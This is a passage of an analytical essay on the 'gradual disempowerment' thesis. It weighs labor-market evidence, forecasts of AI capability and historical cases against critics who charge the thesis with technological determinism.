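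More recent data are mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 signs that AI is transforming the economy as a whole, and seven of them showed no evidence of it as of May 2026. But the lab also found that employment trends in an occupation are correlated with the use of AI to automate tasks, though not with its use to assist workers. The lab's earlier *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work.

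A decline in employment among young workers could easily go unnoticed in national totals. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample when ChatGPT appeared, so if they lost a fifth of their jobs, total employment would fall by just 1.5%.

All of these figures describe employment and income, and leverage could change a great deal before they did:

| Measure | How it could miss a loss of leverage |
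|---|---|
| Labor share | A few irreplaceable specialists could earn so much that the total stayed high |
| Unemployment | Everyone could keep a job that their employer was able to automate whenever they went on strike |
| Missing white-collar jobs | The count could stay the same while AI became able to replace everyone who still had one |
| Layoffs attributed to AI | An employer could replace people as they retired, without laying off anybody |

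The figures can also make it look as if workers have lost leverage when they haven't. If a bank stops hiring junior analysts, its remaining analysts may become harder to replace, because nobody is learning to do their work.

Strikes are more direct evidence of workers' leverage. In October 2024 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and they won a raise of about 62% over six years and a contract that restricted automation. They had this leverage because the ports couldn't move containers without them. Researchers could learn more by recording how much work employers continue with AI during strikes, and whether that amount is growing.

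### How long the rest might take

As of December 2026, AI can do many well-specified office tasks as well as professionals, often for much less money, so that part of the capability premise has come true. It is still a forecast that AI will be able to do open-ended jobs without anyone checking its work, that it will be able to do most physical work, and that machines will be cheaper than people almost everywhere.

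In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before the end of the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). Without that assumption, the medians could only be later, since some respondents may think it won't happen by 2100.

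The poll's milestone required more of AI in office work than the gradual disempowerment argument does. An employer can replace an average accountant with AI that is no better than average, and humans could keep a few occupations without most people having any leverage. But the milestone doesn't include robots, and without them workers could still stop production. The forecasters answered before the mathematical results and the large improvement in robot control later that year, and some might give earlier dates now.

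AI companies expect faster progress, though usually toward narrower goals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Both could happen while AI still failed at nursing or at Epoch's research planning, so these forecasts are compatible with the dates around 2050. They would conflict if automated researchers then quickly enabled AI to do all the remaining work, which many people at the companies expect.

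Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year and a half later, unemployment is 4.0%. His forecast runs until 2030, but the early part of its range has passed.

Some of these dates would come much sooner if recent trends continued. On the Remote Labor Index, AI's odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 7.5-fold between October 2025 and July 2026. If they kept rising at that rate, AI would complete 59% of the projects by spring 2027 and 91% by early 2028. Playground calculates that if the recent pace holds, within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test of real robots, for about $12 each.

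Neither calculation is a safe prediction. The rise in the Remote Labor Index came partly from larger budgets and better supporting software, and Playground's calculation is based on three unusually good months. Both also use fixed lists of tasks that people have already specified. Even if AI reached 100% on every such list, people might still have to choose the tasks for the next one, and the tests don't measure whether AI could make that choice without them.

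## Is the argument technologically determinist?

The charge of technological determinism is that Kulveit and colleagues leave out decisions that could change the course of AI, and so treat a future that depends on human choices as one that technology has already settled. Investors could stop paying for better models, legislatures could ban some uses of them, and employers could decline to use AI that works. Anyone who extrapolates a trend in AI's abilities leaves out the same kinds of decisions.

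In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) distinguishes a strong version of determinism, in which technology dictates social change, from a weak one, in which technology and society influence each other but technology has more influence. Social constructivism is the opposing view that people decide what to build and how to use it. For example, nineteenth-century inventors had rival ideas of what a bicycle should be, and the technology itself did not guarantee that today's design would win.

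Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, who published a typology of determinist claims in 2015, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that "technological determinism" is mainly a critic's term. He thinks it covers several ideas, some of them sensible. Critics usually attack the idea, found in Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, that technology is a force that carries people along. *Technological momentum* is the milder idea that past investment makes a path hard to leave. For example, a city that has spread out to suit cars can't easily be rebuilt for walking. *Technological politics* is the idea that people build their aims into objects, as when Paris built straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot. Langdon Winner added that people invent things faster than they learn the consequences, so nobody really controls the direction of technology.

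In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each handover to AI makes the next more likely, and nobody has to want the result. Their argument therefore relies on momentum and unintended consequences, neither of which implies that people had no choice at the start.

Dafoe also noticed that researchers who study particular inventors and meetings tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that hardly anyone chose. Both can be right. For example, a manager may be quite free to keep her staff this year, even if firms that keep their staff tend to disappear over 50 years.

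### If and when

The claim "if AI can do nearly all work at competitive cost, people could lose their influence" is not determinist, because it leaves open whether AI will ever be that capable.

The claim becomes determinist when someone treats the condition as certain whatever people decide. Confidence alone doesn't make it determinist. A forecaster who gives very capable AI a 95% chance because investors badly want it is predicting what investors will do, and would lower the figure if investors changed their minds. The lab employee Teslo quoted, who thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped, came much closer to determinism.

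Kulveit and colleagues sometimes write "once" where their argument supports only "if". But they write that money will stop flowing mainly to workers "by default" if AI replaces human labor. A default is what happens unless someone intervenes, and they say that intervening is currently possible. Their argument could still be determinist if they assumed that AI must keep improving, that institutions must adopt it, or that nobody could effectively resist.

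Dafoe offers a reason to think discoveries in AI are hard to prevent. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. If those ideas had come late, he argues, cheap computing would soon have let some PhD student stumble on them. His argument applies better to ideas than to the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

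Jedlička points out that AI reached this stage through political and business decisions. American governments supported the computer industry with research money and tax relief, and fortunes from the dot-com era later helped fund companies such as OpenAI. This is good evidence that technology didn't develop by its own logic, though it doesn't show that other decisions would have prevented AI, since another country might have built it. Kulveit and colleagues also give a political and economic cause for AI progress, writing that states compete in AI research for economic and strategic advantage. So they expect AI to keep improving for largely the same reason they expect institutions to adopt it.

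### The competition argument

Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The reasoning behind this has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do some job better or more cheaply than people.
2. A few organizations hand the job over and gain money, customers or military strength.
3. Their rivals either copy them or shrink.
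4. After enough rounds, nearly all the organizations left are ones that replaced people, whatever their leaders originally wanted.

The argument does not require technology to have a will of its own. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on competition between states, in which MacInnes and co-authors write that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

Dafoe had proposed a similar mechanism in 2015. Historians who reject determinism like to say that technology merely opens a door. Jedlička approvingly cites the military historian Alex Roland, who argues that people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he agrees technology opens a door but thinks that "military–economic competition" forces people through it. If one group uses a new technology to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources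 to that group.

Dafoe gives more weight to war than Kulveit and colleagues do. This matters because governments can suspend competition between firms, but no authority can do the same for rival states. If the law requires a human doctor to approve every operation, no hospital loses patients to a rival that has replaced its doctors. Laws against child labor work the same way. Competition therefore forces firms to replace people only where the law allows it, or where foreign firms can undersell the ones that obey. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

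There is some evidence that rivalry between states speeds up adoption. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology partly to be less vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition makes leaders more willing to support new technology. But a country that adopts a technology sooner under pressure might have adopted it later anyway, so this is better evidence about when countries adopt technology than about whether they can refuse it for good.

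Competition can override refusal only if the rivalry is strong, the advantage is large, and the rivals can't make an agreement that works. The advantage must also come from replacing people almost completely. If a country that uses AI everywhere but keeps people in charge of important decisions does nearly as well as one that hands those decisions to AI, competition gives it no reason to remove those people.

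Keeping people in charge would put a country further behind over time if it slowed economic growth than if it reduced output by a fixed percentage. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and only one insists on human control. If this permanently lowers its output by 5%, its economy stays at 95% of its rival's size. If it instead lowers annual growth from 10% to 8%, the rival's economy is 2.5 times as large after 50 years and more than 6 times as large after 100. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a growing gap, mainly that AI will make decisions too quickly and on too large a scale for people to oversee, but they don't estimate its size.

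A country might survive even if its economy falls far behind a rival's. India's economy is roughly ten times the size of Pakistan's, but Pakistan remains independent, partly because it has nuclear weapons. Countries can stay poor for a very long time, whereas a firm that falls that far behind usually goes bankrupt.

### Japan's guns and America's germ weapons

Dafoe's main example of competition overriding refusal is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the technology. This overstates the loss, because Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in modest numbers. But the shoguns did restrict firearms and most foreign contact for over two centuries, while European weapons improved enormously.

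They could do this because Japan was at peace and the sea kept rivals away. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded that Japan open its ports. He gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new Meiji government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. All the conditions for competition to win were now present, because the rivalry was strong, steamships and modern artillery gave an overwhelming advantage, and Japan had no way to persuade the Western powers to give them up.

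In Japan, though, competition made the army depend on more people. The government introduced conscription in 1873 and came to rely on commoners for fighting that had been the privilege of the samurai. Modern rifles had made a large army of ordinary men more effective than a small warrior class. Competition favors the most effective methods, and in the nineteenth century these often involved more people. It would push people out only if AI working alone outperformed people working with AI, so the competition argument still depends on the capability premise.

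Biological weapons show how a country can keep refusing a technology despite strong rivalry. In 1969, during the Cold War, President Nixon renounced them and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built a program that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system and failed to stop this. But the United States didn't resume making such weapons even after defectors revealed the program, and cheating didn't prevent the Soviet Union's collapse.

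The American refusal held because the weapons offered little advantage. They were hard to control, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If full replacement gave only a small advantage over keeping people in charge, countries could refuse it even without a reliable treaty. If the advantage were as large as Perry's, they would need an agreement they could check. Inspectors can count data centers far more easily than they can find out which decisions the AI inside them is making.

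Dafoe's other example suggests that competition can also work without a threat of invasion. Britain long relied on small local power companies, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its preference for local government. Parliament voted for a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had exposed the weaknesses of the old system, although Dafoe says the old system lasted until the Second World War made its cost excessive. Britain gave up local control of electricity because it was expensive, but its voters lost little of their influence over anything else.

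### Who would push back

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published his critique in August 2026. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario alongside one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI, such as manipulation and surveillance, accumulate until they cause a collapse. He credits both with bringing society into the study of catastrophic risk, but argues that they describe society as a set of interacting systems and leave out people who organize and fight. He uses "determinism" partly to mean this way of building a scenario, so his criticism doesn't depend on what the authors believe about technology in general.

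Jedlička's first objection is that both scenarios contain feedback that reinforces the original change but none that opposes it. Layoffs caused by automation, for example, can lead to more automation if they raise a company's profits and it spends the profits on lobbying for it. They can also lead to less if they anger voters, who then elect a government that restricts automation.

The charge of determinism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation, revolution and the hope that one institution could restrain another. They argue that such efforts may backfire. For instance, a government strong enough to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would also have a great deal of power over what its citizens read and believe. But Kulveit and colleagues don't show that resistance usually backfires, and they never compare the strength of the two kinds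 of feedback.

One example in "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that opposition can win. The paper cites the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes as a case of economic power corrupting other institutions. The campaign delayed action, and many people died as a result. Yet the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to roughly 12%, despite the industry's money. But tobacco companies never employed most of the workforce or supplied most of the government's revenue, and AI companies might one day be much harder to oppose.

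Jedlička also thinks the scenarios neglect how people interpret events. He uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. What people expect from AI could likewise change what happens. Kulveit and colleagues do include one such effect, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and employers will have more reason to use AI. Here too they describe only an expectation that speeds up replacement, although a translators' union that expected the same thing might demand a contract against being replaced.

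### Revolt and timing

Jedlička's second objection is that the scenarios contain no organized opposition. He imagines society dividing into "AI-loyalists", who earn their living from AI or grow attached to it, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence. He expects psychology to strengthen both groups. He cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. But people who feel that something is taking away their freedom often fight to get it back, a response psychologists call *reactance*.

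Jedlička's historical examples are mixed. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–12. Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the machines stayed. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose book on the riots he cites, concluded that the machines did not return on their old scale. Still, farmers eventually mechanized threshing almost everywhere.

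Jedlička thinks people threatened by AI may be better placed to organize, since many are skilled professionals. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. The studios needed them at the time, and AI couldn't yet write a usable season of television.

Resistance works best while companies still need people, so its timing is crucial. Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance and automated security forces could eventually stop even a revolution. Jedlička objects that they assume this without arguing for it. The assumption is reasonable for the end of the process, when machines do most police work, but it doesn't explain why people wouldn't resist earlier.

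Kulveit and colleagues might answer that people will be comfortable in the early years, and that companies will use their wealth to keep public opinion on their side. This could well happen in some countries, but it is harder to believe that it would happen in every country at once, especially if many people lose their jobs before they see the benefits.

### One future or several

Jedlička's third objection is that Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent" even though countries have very different institutions. The European Union regulates markets more heavily than the United States and does more to protect workers. The Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies use AI and what the public hears about it. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results in each place.

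Dafoe adds that early choices can last. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over the distance between the rails, and most of the network still uses the width it chose. A country that reserved certain decisions for people early on might likewise build its courts and ministries around that rule. Dafoe suspects historians often exaggerate such effects, because the technology that lasted may have been better from the start.

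Kulveit and colleagues consider countries that go their own way, but expect competition to defeat them. So whether the different paths eventually converge depends on the conditions that were present in Japan's case but missing in the biological weapons case. Jedlička shows that countries are likely to start out on different paths, but says little about what would keep them there if rivals gained a large advantage.

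Kulveit and colleagues note that employers must pay human workers a minimum wage, make social contributions and meet safety standards, while AI faces few equivalent rules. Part of AI's advantage over human workers therefore comes from law, and a government could shrink it by taxing human labor and AI more equally. Their proposals include taxes on AI revenue, required human oversight, limits on what AI may own, and AI "delegates" to represent people's interests. They would have little reason to propose these if they thought the outcome was fixed. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around the rules when the prohibited uses are more valuable.

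### Expecting the singularity

Jedlička's main proposal separates two events that people usually imagine together. The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical threshold at which AI surpasses people or begins to improve itself explosively. His *social singularity* is a sudden change in society caused by people expecting that threshold. It could occur years before AI reached the threshold, or even if AI never did. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest or a delay in regulation wouldn't count.

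If enough people believed that AI would soon leave them powerless, they might revolt and stop this while they still had leverage as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. This is a good answer to the problem of timing. Warnings like those of Kulveit and colleagues could therefore help prevent what they describe.

Jedlička acknowledges that the upheaval could also go badly. A government might suppress it and emerge stronger, delaying change for decades, or the public might ignore the warnings. He notes that people who lived through revolutions often failed to see them coming, so he doesn't try to predict when a social singularity would happen. He also grants that events could follow the gradual disempowerment scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

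These concessions weaken his critique. He argues persuasively that the path to disempowerment would be rougher than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, with conflict, reversals and differences between countries. But he doesn't specify when opposition would be strong enough to change the outcome, so he can't show that disempowerment is unlikely. Their conclusion doesn't require a smooth path. During Britain's industrialization, machines kept spreading through riots, repression and decades of political struggle.

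### Slow organizations

Other critics think organizations will slow AI down without any revolt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Tawil counted among the "patient", compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great change through ordinary human institutions. They explicitly reject technological determinism, especially the idea of AI as an agent that decides its own future.

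They divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns these into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if the methods improve quickly. For example, a hospital that buys scan-reading software still has to test it, rearrange its staff's work and settle who is liable for mistakes. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that their case for slow effects on jobs rests on such delays in diffusion.

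The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that advanced AI would not diffuse slowly and that AI progress has no strict speed limits. Evidence from present-day workplaces can't fully resolve the disagreement, because how fast a technology spreads depends partly on how much help it needs. Much of the delay comes from people having to learn new software and reorganize their work around it. AI that could learn a company's procedures by itself would remove some of that delay, but it wouldn't change the law on who is liable when a patient dies.

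Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but still think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They chart rival views by how seriously each takes AI's potential and how seriously it takes the obstacles. They use "technological determinism" to mean the view that superintelligence will transform society by sweeping the obstacles away. They find this view among AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing AI research because they see no other defense.

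The label "technologically determinist" doesn't fit Kulveit and colleagues well. They take AI's potential seriously, but in their scenario people remove the obstacles to its use, because human oversight costs money and rivals are doing without it. The slowness of organizations is a weaker objection to this scenario, since a hospital that needs 20 years to reorganize may still end up with very few staff.

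People can also change these obstacles, and Kapoor and colleagues want to change some of them. The usual reply to the claim that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases is that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but sensibly ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. People will therefore remove many bottlenecks on purpose, for good reasons, and they may not notice which ones were preserving their influence.

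### A later date or a different ending

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced and people spend more and more of their working time controlling it. They then ask what comes after that and answer, "We do not know." They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but couldn't have predicted computers. So they don't deny that AI might eventually do nearly all work, but they think it is too early to plan for that.

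*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the "normal" view may describe a radical change that arrives gradually. Its author understands Narayanan to expect that AI will take over many kinds of work, including most of the decisions Tim Cook made as Apple's chief executive. When machines replaced muscle, people could turn to work that used their brains. The author asks what role is left for human brains once machines replace those too.

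Electricity, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples, shows that slow diffusion can leave the endpoint unchanged. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had to redesign their buildings before electricity was much use to them, and motors took about 20 years to supply half of it. But steam engines still disappeared almost completely from factory floors.

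But that is a technical endpoint, and gradual disempowerment concerns a political one. British industry mechanized over roughly a century, during which workers formed unions, gained legal protection for them and won the vote. If every factory had mechanized in five years, the machines might have been the same, but workers would have had far less time to organize. Slow adoption can therefore change who controls a technology even if it doesn't change what the technology ends up doing.

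British workers won those rights while employers needed them. People facing AI would likewise have to use a delay to secure laws, ownership or international agreements before they lost their leverage. Dafoe's caution about steering technology applies to one popular suggestion, building AI that complements people rather than replacing them. Whoever tries this has to identify two workable paths, predict where each leads, and persuade someone with money to take the better one. Dafoe still thinks such efforts are worthwhile, and gives the example of seat belts, which someone could have invented before cars became common.

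A slow transition also makes it easier to put off action. People would have an obvious reason to organize against a sudden wave of layoffs, but they have little to protest when a company stops replacing retired staff. If AI takes 40 years to spread instead of 10, people have 30 more years to protect their influence, but they will still lose it if they don't use that time.
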